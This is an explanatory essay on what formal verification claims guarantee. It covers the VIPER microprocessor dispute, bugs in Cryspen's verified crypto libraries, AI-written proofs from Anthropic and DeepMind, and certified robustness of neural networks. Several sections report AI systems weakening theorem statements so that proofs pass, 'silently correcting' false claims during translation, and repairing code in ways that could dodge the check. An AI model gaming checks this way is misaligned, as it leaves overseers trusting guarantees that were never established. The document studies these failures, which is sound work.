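The project leader, Kershaw (1989), claimed "a complete chain of proof" from the gate-level designs to the specification. In his later foreword to the NASA report, he accepted that Cohn's proof was incomplete in several areas involving arithmetic. He also accepted, mentioning Fetzer, that strictly speaking nobody can claim a proof of any physical device. He remained confident in the design because of informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips.

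Fetzer's objection applies to every chip, so no further work on VIPER could have answered it. Cohn's objection was that a particular piece of mathematics was unfinished, and somebody could have finished it. A customer who heard only about Fetzer's objection might think the complaint about VIPER was purely philosophical.

That is roughly how the Ministry presented it to Parliament. In May 1991 the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle referred to a "debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was "proved" (Hansard, 1991). He said Cambridge's comments concerned the rigour of the proof, nobody had found an error in the design, and VIPER was still the best microprocessor available for safety-critical work. He also said the Ministry did not use it in any safety-critical system. Three years earlier, another minister had expected it to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard,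 1988).

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, thought the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". This view has some support, since Pygott had published the simulation method under the title "Formal Proof of a Correspondence". But Cohn reported that VIPER's designers themselves took "verification" to mean complete, formal proof in an explicit logic. Even if simulation counts as proof, the chain was incomplete, because nobody had connected the block level to the top.

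### Charter goes to law

Cohn's report reached RSRE in May 1988. Charter said it didn't see the findings until mid-1989, according to the Computer Weekly article. Marconi, which was making the circuits, had still not seen either Cohn's report or NASA's in July 1990, and was holding back until the Ministry told it what anyone could guarantee. Teknis, an Australian company, had spent 18 months building a signalling and level-crossing system around VIPER, a project worth A$12 million. It threatened to sue Charter and the Ministry for misrepresentation. The Ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words".

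Charter sued the Ministry in January 1991. The Independent reported that Charter accused the Ministry of negligently misrepresenting what the chip could do and how large its market would be. Charter complained that nobody had proved the design, so it had wasted its money, staff and time. The Ministry denied this and required Charter to put up £75,000 as security for legal costs. Charter stopped trading on 2 May, gave up the case and arranged to go into voluntary liquidation on 4 June. Its managing director, Digby Dyke, said the company failed because of losses on VIPER and the Ministry's refusal to renew unrelated contracts.

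No court therefore decided whether the claim of proof was false or who was responsible for it. Charter's position would have been awkward, because it had repeated the claim in its advertising. Brock and Hunt quote one such advertisement, by Dyke. But the company had good reason to believe the claim, because Cullyer and Pygott had made the same one about the gate-level designs in an engineering journal in 1987.

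The Ministry said that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. The people who suffered had built a business on the claim that the chip was proved correct. By May 1991 the Australians were so far along with their system that switching to another chip would have been difficult.

### A verified cryptographic library

VIPER's customers could not inspect the gate-level designs, which the manufacturers kept secret. Today anyone can inspect many verified products. Cryspen publishes the source code and proofs of libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, and also maintains hpke-rs, which encrypts messages using a recipient's public key. The messaging app Signal relies on both.

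An undated copy of the project's introductory page, *libcrux*, calls the project "the formally verified crypto library" and refers readers to other documents for the details of the proofs. Cryspen's website, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, described one component as "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence", meaning that it doesn't crash, it gives the right answers, and its timing doesn't depend on secrets. The company also advertised "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026).

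Symbolic Software belongs to Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who audits other people's software. It is another firm in the same field, and in May 2026 Symbolic Software released a direct competitor to hpke-rs. Some of Kobeissi's wording is also unfair. The first post, from February, begins by saying that Cryspen's phrases amount to a claim that libcrux is "free of bugs", and towards the end puts those words in quotation marks as if Cryspen had used them. But Kobeissi published the faulty lines of code, so readers can check the technical findings without trusting either company. (Some versions of Kobeissi's posts and papers call Cryspen "CE Labs".)

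*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine are in unverified code and four are in the specifications and proofs.

### Faults outside the proofs

The most dangerous of the nine was in hpke-rs. The program numbers the messages it sends under one key and uses the number to make a nonce, a value that must never repeat with the same key. It stored the number in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the number went back to zero and the nonces began to repeat. A server sending 1,000 messages a second would reach that point in about 50 days.

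The program checked for this, but it compared the counter with a limit too large for any 32-bit number to reach. Testing might not have revealed the mistake either. When a number overflows in Rust, a test build stops with an error, but a release build, which users normally run, continues without one.

As with the Wi-Fi attack, someone who intercepts two messages encrypted with the same key and nonce can cancel out the keystream. With AES-GCM, one of the encryption methods hpke-rs supports, an attacker can also recover the key that authenticates messages and forge new ones. Few applications send billions of messages in a single session, so the risk was confined to very busy systems, and the repair changed one addition in the code.

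Another fault was at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Cryspen's verified AES-GCM program correctly returned an error when a message had been tampered with, but the unverified code that called it crashed instead of passing the error on. One malformed message could therefore stop the whole process. A programmer had disabled the line that would have handled the error properly.

Faults of this kind can also go unnoticed on the developers' own machines. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting data on two types of computer. Some processors have an instruction that helps compute SHA-3, a standard way to condense data into a short fingerprint. For processors without it, libcrux used substitute code that passed the wrong arguments. The advisory on GitLab describes the result as "incorrect shared secrets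 and invalid signatures".

### Faults inside the proofs

Two of the other four vulnerabilities concern ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes both.

ML-KEM saves space by squeezing numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits. To expand one again, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Division on whole numbers rounds down, so a program that wants the nearest number first adds half of the divisor:

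```
standard:       (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
specification:  (3329·x + 1664) / 2^d
```

The author of Cryspen's specification had copied 1,664 from the squeezing step, where the divisor is 3,329 and 1,664 is the right amount to add. When d is 1, the standard turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665. The specification turns them into 832 and 2,496. (Symbolic Software's post also exaggerates a little. It says that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d in use, but when d is 11 they agree on more than two-thirds of inputs, including 0.)

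The running program used the correct formula, so nobody received a wrong key because of the mistake in the specification. A sound checker could not have accepted a proof that the program met the specification, because the two give different answers. Attempting the proof would therefore have exposed the mistake, contrary to Symbolic Software's argument that even a finished proof would only have shown that the program met a wrong specification. The mistake survived from August 2024 because Cryspen's build system was set to "admit" the relevant file, which means accepting its proofs without checking them.

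The other example is a false lemma in a proof about libcrux. It was about a function that unpacks 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, but it stated that every number the function produces fits into a single bit. Someone had apparently copied the lemma from a one-bit version and forgotten to change the limit. Unless somebody changed a setting, the build system skipped this file and others that were slow to check. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automatic process that changed the setting.

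Cryspen's published status table nevertheless had three "yes" entries for the file, including one for correctness. A comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax", meaning the prover had not fully checked it. Flyingpenguin, a blog that takes Kobeissi's side, claims that only 58.4% of the ML-KEM code in use had checked proofs, and that the version for most phones had none.

Calling these errors "vulnerabilities" is a stretch, since an attacker can't exploit a specification that no computer runs. But for a buyer who is paying for proof, they are more worrying than the counter, because a false lemma can survive only if nobody has checked the proof that contains it, whereas every library has bugs outside its proofs.

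### Cryspen's answer

Cryspen's chief research scientist replied on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), which says that a library can use formal verification and still have bugs. Bhargavan gives the example of HACL*, an older library that he helped to write, which has 245,000 lines of verified source. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found errors in the few unverified parts, which include 1,800 lines of supporting code. Bhargavan argues that proof lets reviewers concentrate on these parts, and the researchers who tested verified distributed systems had found the same.

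Bhargavan is equally frank about libcrux, not all of which is verified. Users must also trust the Rust compiler, the translation tool and the prover. The library is a pre-release version, tested on only a few kinds of computer. Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program is free of timing leaks, and Bhargavan asks anyone seriously worried about them to talk to the company before using the library. He admits that he introduced the SHA-3 fault. He also announced that Cryspen had begun rewriting its documentation to make the limits clearer.

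Two of Bhargavan's statements are harder to accept. One is that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software replied the same day by pointing to the errors in ML-KEM. If "code" means only the program that runs, the statement may still be true, because Kobeissi did not show that any of those errors made the program give a wrong answer. But a proof against a wrong specification does not show that the program is correct, and Bhargavan had himself counted HACL*'s specification errors among that project's bugs.

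The other is that every change to the repository must "reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it. This conflicts with the build files that Symbolic Software reproduced, which skip some of the proofs by default. The build files are better evidence than a general description of company policy.

Bhargavan did not mention hpke-rs or its counter. Symbolic Software says Cryspen closed the repairs it had proposed, blocked its account, called its work "not a good-faith attempt" to improve security, and then adopted the repairs four days later under the chief executive's name. Cryspen did credit Kobeissi for one of the reports, in an advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA 435G FCV3 8J26*. The quarrel matters because many users learn about faults only from such advisories. An outside programmer filed the advisory for the SHA-3 fault.

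### Can the translation be trusted?

In April Kobeissi turned to Hax, the tool that connects Cryspen's programs to their proofs. Cryspen uses the prover F*, which can't read Rust, so Hax translates the Rust into F*'s language in 35 steps, and F* checks proofs about the translation. If the translation changes the program's meaning, the proof is about a different program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi 2026) presents five small programs designed to expose such changes, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* explains them.

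One of them prepares a secret key for the signature method Ed25519, which requires a certain bit to be set to 0. Kobeissi's program sets it to 1. The next line, which only the prover uses, tells it to assume that the bit is 0. F* now has two contradictory facts, so it accepts every later claim in that function. This is a vacuous proof, like the one about the midpoint function with two incompatible preconditions. Ordinary tests of signing and checking a message still pass.

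Hax treats every addition as if an overflow would stop the program. That is true in test builds but not in release builds, where the program can continue with a wrong number in a situation that the proof has ruled out. The counter in hpke-rs failed this way, although nobody had tried to prove anything about it.

A third uses ChaCha20, an encryption method that repeatedly rotates the bits of 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Hax's library specifies to F* only that a rotation produces some 32-bit number, so F* would also accept a program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places. Standard tests would catch that particular mistake at once.

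F* accepted these three programs in full. It rejected the other two, though Kobeissi attributes this to an unrelated limitation of the prover and says real projects work around it by admitting such files unchecked.

All five are demonstrations that Kobeissi wrote, so they don't show that libcrux contains similar faults. The Ed25519 example also works only if a programmer writes a false assumption in the code, where a reviewer can search for it. Kobeissi accepts that Hax gives real guarantees for simple arithmetic and for loops with a fixed number of repetitions. The paper does establish that Hax belongs in the trusted base, as Bhargavan had already said, and it gives reviewers a list of places to look.

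### Where the limits got lost

In both cases the makers knew their proofs had limits. RSRE knew NEXT left out resets and time-outs, and from May 1988 it had Cohn's account of everything else that was missing. Within a week of Kobeissi's first post, Bhargavan could list what libcrux's proofs did not cover.

With VIPER, the written record was accurate but did not reach the people who needed it. Cohn's warning was in a 114-page technical report, which RSRE had for about a year before Charter saw it, if Charter's account is right. Charter's brochure had also come out five months before Cohn's report on the block level, and RSRE apparently did nothing to correct it afterwards. In 1989, Kershaw was still writing about a complete chain of proof.

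The verification record for libcrux was public from the start, but parts of it were wrong. As often happens, the slogan on the front page left out some of the detail in the technical documents. But even a careful customer who checked the status table would have read "yes" next to a file whose proofs the build system skipped. Only the build settings showed what the prover had really checked, and few customers would think to read those.

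Openness made the mistakes much easier to find. Kobeissi needed only a copy of the repository, whereas Brock and Hunt had to travel to interview VIPER's designers and still found no documentation of some of the simulations. Openness also makes possible a remedy that RSRE didn't have. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both, but the two projects handled them very differently. He looked for systematic documentation, clear statements of scope, and automatic checking of the proofs.

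Cohn's rule would have improved the advertising for both products. VIPER's would have said something like "verified at the major-state level, excluding arithmetic, resets and time-outs", which would have told Charter what it was buying. The libcrux status table already gave the level for each file, so that case calls for an addition to the rule. A claim should also record when a checker last ran the whole proof and which parts it skipped. The build system can write this record automatically, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on sales staff.

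## What has been shown when an AI writes the proof?

The false lemma in libcrux survived because no checker had run on the file that contained it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind each announced a project in which AI agents wrote millions of lines of proof, and this time a checker had accepted the proofs. A checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the steps, so a checked proof is as good from an AI as from a person. This doesn't hold if the checker has a bug, like the one behind the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, because an AI that tries thousands of approaches is more likely than a person to exploit the bug by accident.

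People couldn't read proofs of this size and don't have to, but they do have to read the theorem, and the model of the computer that the theorem refers to, before they can say what the AI has shown.

### No crashes in 239 test programs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on 22 October 2026, reports work with a company called Theorem. The two companies took their specifications from existing tests. Many open-source libraries come with fuzz harnesses, short programs that take a string of bytes from a fuzzer and pass it to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these harnesses continuously to look for crashes.

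Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the method works. The engineers compile a library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with extra checks that turn a silent memory error into a crash. Software then generates a theorem from the compiled program and from formal models of RISC-V and Linux. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, the new name for Coq, and Rocq checks it. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. In words, the theorem for each program is roughly this:

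> Given any input smaller than 64 MB, this compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, no matter how the modelled Linux responds or where it places the program in memory.

The team proved this for 239 harnesses, or "entry points", from 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the model covers programs with one thread, a fixed amount of memory and static linking, meaning everything the program needs is built into one file. The article also notes that the libraries may still have other bugs.

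Within those limits the result is very strong, because it covers far more inputs than any fuzzer could try. The work also found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only on inputs tens of megabytes long, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) names one of them, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

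When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library, and the software generated a new theorem about the repaired version for Claude to prove. This creates a loophole, because deleting the difficult parts of a program can also stop it from crashing. The team therefore penalised repairs, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a repair affected, and logged every change for auditing. For these libraries, the theorem is about the repaired version, which may not be the one people have installed.

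Anthropic is publishing proofs only for programs that needed no repairs. Lim and colleagues counted public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries, so outsiders can recheck about a quarter of them.

Some of the theorems cover more than crashes. If a harness also asserts that data is unchanged after compression and decompression, as lean-zip's main theorem does, the proof covers that too. OpenNET reports that Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the format. That result is much closer to functional correctness than a no-crash theorem is.

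### One route through a library

A harness usually calls a few of a library's functions, in one order. Lim and colleagues constructed a small library to show why this matters. A caller opens some data, reads it in pieces and closes it again. The reading function works like this, where size is the length of the data and pos is how far the caller has read:

```
read(buffer, len):
    if pos ≥ size:  return 0
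    if len > size:  len = size        (should compare with size − pos)
    copy len bytes, starting at pos, into buffer
    pos = pos + len
```

The harness opens the data, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. On that first read pos is 0, so comparing len with size is correct and the program never crashes. Claude could prove the theorem for every input up to 64 MB.

Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and an application asks for 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at position 40. Since 40 is less than 64, the function doesn't shorten the request, and it copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the data. The function is meant for reading data in pieces, but the harness never does this, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

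Lim and colleagues then looked at 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions that each library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. These figures don't measure the order of the calls or the arguments passed, so a harness that calls every function may still miss a bug like the one above. But the functions a harness does call are often the ones that handle data from strangers, where a memory error is most dangerous.

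Their alternative is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions: open, read 40 bytes, read 40 more, close. It skips any instruction that breaks the library's rules, such as reading before opening. A proof that this harness never crashes would cover every application that follows the rules. An AI system wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and they call 89.3% of the functions on average. Fuzzing the libraries with them revealed new bugs.

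Nobody has announced proofs for these harnesses, though, and those proofs will be harder to write. The existing proofs can follow one fixed sequence of calls from a fresh start. A proof about every sequence needs a fact that remains true after each call, such as that pos never exceeds size, and somebody has to find one for each library. The harness is also a specification, so if the AI misread the documentation and wrote too strict a rule, the theorem would not cover some legitimate applications. Lim and colleagues checked the rules against the documentation by hand.

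### The computers people use

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Anthropic pointed out that most use x86 or ARM processors and link their programs dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes that remark and presents a proof by the security company Zellic and its partner V12 about an x86 program that contains glibc.

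Zellic's setting is much more complicated than Anthropic's. The C library in Anthropic's RISC-V programs uses 14 instructions, including four jumps, to compare two pieces of text. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and glibc runs it before the programmer's own code starts.

Zellic's first release therefore proves less and covers fewer programs. Its main theorem describes how every run that reaches the programmer's code must end. The theorem also allows a run to crash during glibc's start-up, but limits what the run can output before the crash. A program that always crashed during start-up could satisfy the theorem, but one successful run rules that out. The proof assumes the particular processor in Zellic's test machine, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. The program is still statically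 linked, so Zellic has closed only part of the gap that Anthropic described.

### What DeepMind proved about Signal

On 10 November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified "the core cryptographic protections in Signal down to machine instructions". Earlier protocol proofs, such as the one for the Wi-Fi handshake, did not show whether real programs followed the design. DeepMind addressed both the security of the design and whether the program followed it by proving security properties of a compiled program.

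According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), that program is a small command-line tool for 64-bit ARM processors. It uses Signal's library libsignal to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages, but it isn't the Signal app. The proofs don't cover the rest of libsignal or key generation. A fault that made keys easy to guess would expose every message without contradicting any of the theorems.

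DeepMind's agents proved two kinds of result. The first concerns attackers with ordinary computers, and covers four properties:

- Confidentiality: outsiders can't read the messages.
- Authenticity: outsiders can't forge them.
- Forward secrecy: somebody who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: once an intruder loses access, later messages become secret again.

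These proofs are computational, meaning they treat messages as strings of bits and assume that certain building blocks, such as the encryption function, are hard to break. The other result, that the initial handshake stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer, has a symbolic proof. This proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, so it can show that the protocol never reveals the key, but not that the encryption itself would withstand a quantum computer.

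Accounts of the project differ on the proof's length. Kohli and Chaudhuri write "over three million lines" in their summary, while Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, says over six million. The best figure is about 6.5 million, which EconoTimes takes from the technical paper. The three-million figure may be an earlier count or cover only part of the work.

People have to trust 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor description, more than twice the length of the verified C code in seL4. The agents produced the proofs in four weeks and flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

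DeepMind also tested whether its specification was strong enough to expose a fault. The team put two bugs that had already been fixed back into copies of the program, and the system proved that each copy violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is good evidence that those theorems aren't vacuous, but weaker evidence about other kinds of faults, because the team knew about both bugs in advance. The test didn't involve the four properties in the computational proofs.

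### From the theorem to the headline

The headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, ends with "to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries". It leaves out the 239 harnesses, so readers can't tell from it that most of each library may lie outside the proof. Ferreira (2026), in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, introduces the Signal result as "one heck of a security blanket". Other coverage was more careful. Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, separates what DeepMind proved from a claim of "zero bugs", and the two EconoTimes headlines mention the test programs, which shows that a headline can include the limits.

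Like journalists, Anthropic and DeepMind used broad language. Anthropic's article begins by saying that "we need ways to prove that code is free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. This is an aim, and the article discusses limitations further down, but a reader who stops early will remember the aim. DeepMind's title refers to verification of "Signal's Protocol", but the proof covers only one-to-one messages in a test program.

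Researchers used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) says that they proved a precise theorem "rather than some vague 'xv6 is correct or bug-free'". Their proof has about 1.6 million lines for 6,657 lines of kernel code, and they found 11 bugs during the work.

### A false claim with a valid proof

In Anthropic's project, software generated the theorems from existing tests, and in DeepMind's, human experts decided what to prove, so neither AI could make its job easier by choosing a weaker theorem. Many programmers now ask an AI to write the specification and the model as well as the proof, which lets it choose a theorem that is easier to prove.

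*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a typical case. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Claude formalise another of the company's products in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but they don't dispute the results. They argue that a method can be excellent at finding bugs without showing that the remaining code is correct.

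An AI that is trained or instructed to get a proof accepted can succeed by finding the proof or by changing the statement until the proof is easy. The checker accepts both. An AI can also finish the proof before anybody has read the statement, whereas when proofs took months, the people writing them had time to notice that a statement was wrong, as Cohn did with the model of VIPER.

An AI can change a statement without any intention to cheat. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, give a neat example. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times as large, which is 45. The researchers replaced 45 with 51, which makes the claim false, and gave it to Kimina, an AI system trained to translate mathematics into Lean. Kimina produced this:

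```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ means that x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5, so the assumption h can never be true. The theorem therefore holds vacuously, and Lean will accept a proof of it. When the claim had the correct number, Kimina made x a real number, and the assumption is satisfied when x is about 1.465.

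Cornish and colleagues measured how common this is using 12,784 steps from solutions to math problems, from school to olympiad level. They made a false version of each step, and eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean. An automatic prover then tried to prove or disprove each translation. If it proved the translation of a false step, the AI system had almost certainly changed the step's meaning, which the researchers call "silent correction". The method underestimates the problem because the prover sometimes fails and a translation can be wrong without turning a false claim into a true one.

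All four systems specially trained for translation often corrected errors silently, and the better they were at translating true steps, the more they did this. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it significantly less. That is encouraging, since the large verification projects of 2026 also use general-purpose models, but these models still corrected some errors silently, which is a problem when the check is meant to catch them.

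*LeanSide* (2026) describes one way this happens, in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a dozen cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Such a statement doesn't compile in Lean, so the system kept revising it until it did. This corrected the student's mistake, although the system had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

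### Statements that compile

Lean can tell whether a statement is well formed, but not whether it means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difference with a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set (for example, all the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends) has a maximum. Swapping two phrases ruins it:

```
faithful:  there is an x such that, for every y,  f(y) ≤ f(x)
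swapped:   for every y, there is an x such that   f(y) ≤ f(x)
```

The first line means that one point x is at least as high as all the others. The second is true of any function, because x can be the same point as y. A third version omits the condition that the set isn't empty, so it is false. Lean compiles all three. People will eventually notice that the false version is wrong, because nobody can prove it, but the swapped second version has a very easy proof, so it looks like a success.

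*Beyond Compilation* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) measures this gap. One AI agent translated 227 mathematical statements from four university textbooks into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful, so nearly three in ten compiled but meant something different from the original. Eighteen of the statements are false as printed or lost some of their context when the researchers extracted them, which is too few to explain the difference. Tolmach and Klaus call the statements graduate-level, but three of the books are for undergraduates, which makes the result look worse.

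Specifications for software have similar problems. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, some allowed wrong outputs, and others ruled out correct ones. When the researchers asked AI models to judge the specifications, the models missed a quarter of the failures. A second AI is therefore useful for reviewing specifications, but not reliable enough to be the only reviewer.

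Automatic checks can remove some of the errors. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) lists 13 kinds of unfaithful statement, all found in work that one large project accepted and later withdrew, with a way to detect each. The project also tries to prove the opposite of any statement that looks false. If that succeeds, reviewers check whether the translation was wrong. This would catch the theorem that is false for empty sets, but not the one with the swapped phrases, because that one is true.

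### Models of the wrong program

An AI can also misdescribe the program. SysMoBench, a benchmark that Tolmach and Klaus discuss, tests how well AI models describe real systems in TLA+, a language for modelling designs. The descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

One task was to describe how etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers, implements a protocol called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. A proof about that specification would show that the published design works, which people already believed, and would miss any mistake etcd's programmers had made.

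The error was smaller in the AI's model of another system, ZooKeeper, whose servers elect a leader by voting. The real code keeps only the latest vote from each server, but the AI's model kept every vote. A proof about elections in that model could depend on votes that the real program has thrown away.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs with a tool that follows fixed rules, ideally one proved correct. Fixing a bug in one of those rules corrects every translation that used it, whereas an AI may make a new mistake each time. Kobeissi's five programs for Hax show that these tools need testing too.

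An easier check is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) did this on a large scale. AI agents copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. Before anyone tried to prove anything about a copy, the agents tested it against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the finished work. By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 418 bug reports. Testing can't show that the copy and the original always agree, but it would probably have exposed a model of etcd that came from a textbook.

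The projects on Signal, xv6, x86 and the OSS-Fuzz libraries avoid the problem in a different way, by reasoning about the compiled program. No AI has to describe the source code, and the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. They still need a model of the processor, which can also be wrong. The xv6 team found a bug in its RISC-V model and another in the tool that converts the model into Lean. But many projects can share a processor model, and each one helps test it, whereas a description of one program is tested only by the people who care about that program.

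### Why Fermat's Last Theorem was easier to judge

Formal verification is much simpler in pure mathematics, where everyone agrees on the statement to be proved. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, working largely on its own, had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, twice as many as the Signal proof, and depends on 29,500 smaller theorems.

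The theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean, already contained that statement without a proof. A program confirmed that Claude's version matched it and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Claude may have given some of the intermediate theorems misleading names or descriptions, but this can't affect the conclusion, because Lean checked that Fermat's theorem follows from their formal statements.

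A bug in Lean could still undermine the result, as the bogus proof of the same theorem showed in September. But there is little doubt that the formal statement matches the theorem, because mathematicians agreed on what the theorem says centuries before Claude proved it. Signal had no such agreed statement, so somebody had to write down what "secure" means for a messaging program on an ARM processor. Anyone who wants to check DeepMind's claim independently has to read 26,000 lines.

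## What is guaranteed when a neural network or AI agent is called certified?

Experts could write a specification for Signal, though it was long. Nobody can write one for a neural network that recognises animals in photographs, because nobody can define a picture of a dog in a formal language. Researchers therefore prove a narrower property that doesn't need such a definition.

The property is certified robustness. A network's answer to a particular input x is certifiably robust if no change smaller than a stated size, R, alters it:

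```
answer(x + change) = answer(x)   for every change with size(change) < R
```

The property matters because an attacker can often make a network misclassify a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that stronger attacks had broken many earlier defences, which had only been shown to resist known attacks. A certificate covers every attack within its radius, including ones not yet invented.

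A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's answer will stay the same when the input changes within set limits, whether or not that answer is right. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, a certificate can guarantee that it will keep making the same mistake. A program that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's answer is both correct and certified. But that figure describes one collection of images, and it may not hold for photographs taken with a different camera or in different weather.

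### A radius from random noise

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomised smoothing, works with networks too large for most other methods of their time. It adds random noise to every number in an image, asks the network to classify many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If a noisy copy gets the top answer with probability p, that answer is safe from any change smaller than:

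R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In a normal distribution, a proportion p of values fall below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from working out the worst case. Suppose 99% of noisy copies get the answer "dog". The network is most vulnerable if all the copies it gets wrong lie on one side of the image, beyond a flat boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. An attacker who moves the image a distance d towards that boundary reduces the proportion of "dog" answers to Φ(2.33 − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution itself. "Dog" keeps its majority until d reaches 2.33σ, which is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other network with the same p does worse, and that p alone can't justify a bigger radius. (If several wrong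 answers share the remaining 1%, their full theorem gives a larger one.)

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. About 99,100 of the copies must agree for the method to treat p as at least 0.99. If it can't show that p is above one half, it abstains. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of unlucky sampling, so 10,000 certificates could include about ten wrong ones.

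The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the original network. If a company certified the smoothed classifier but shipped the original network to avoid classifying each image many times, its product would have no guarantee.

A radius of 1.16 is quite small. It is an ordinary geometric distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. If those numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one of them from 0 to 1 and stay within the radius. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and brightening all of them by one step out of 255 is a change of 1.52. The certificate doesn't cover that change, even though nobody would see it and the network would very probably give the same answer.

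Rotating a photograph by a few degrees usually changes its pixel values by far more than a certificate for small pixel changes allows, because every edge moves to different pixels. A certificate against rotation needs its own definition of a small change and its own proof. The pixel-based definition doesn't apply at all to rewording a question to a chatbot, since replacing a word with a synonym isn't a small change to a pixel.

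In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their best for a radius of 3 used four times as much noise and had a certified accuracy of 12%. Those figures are out of date, but adding more noise still allows a larger radius and makes the images harder to recognise.

### When the computer rounds

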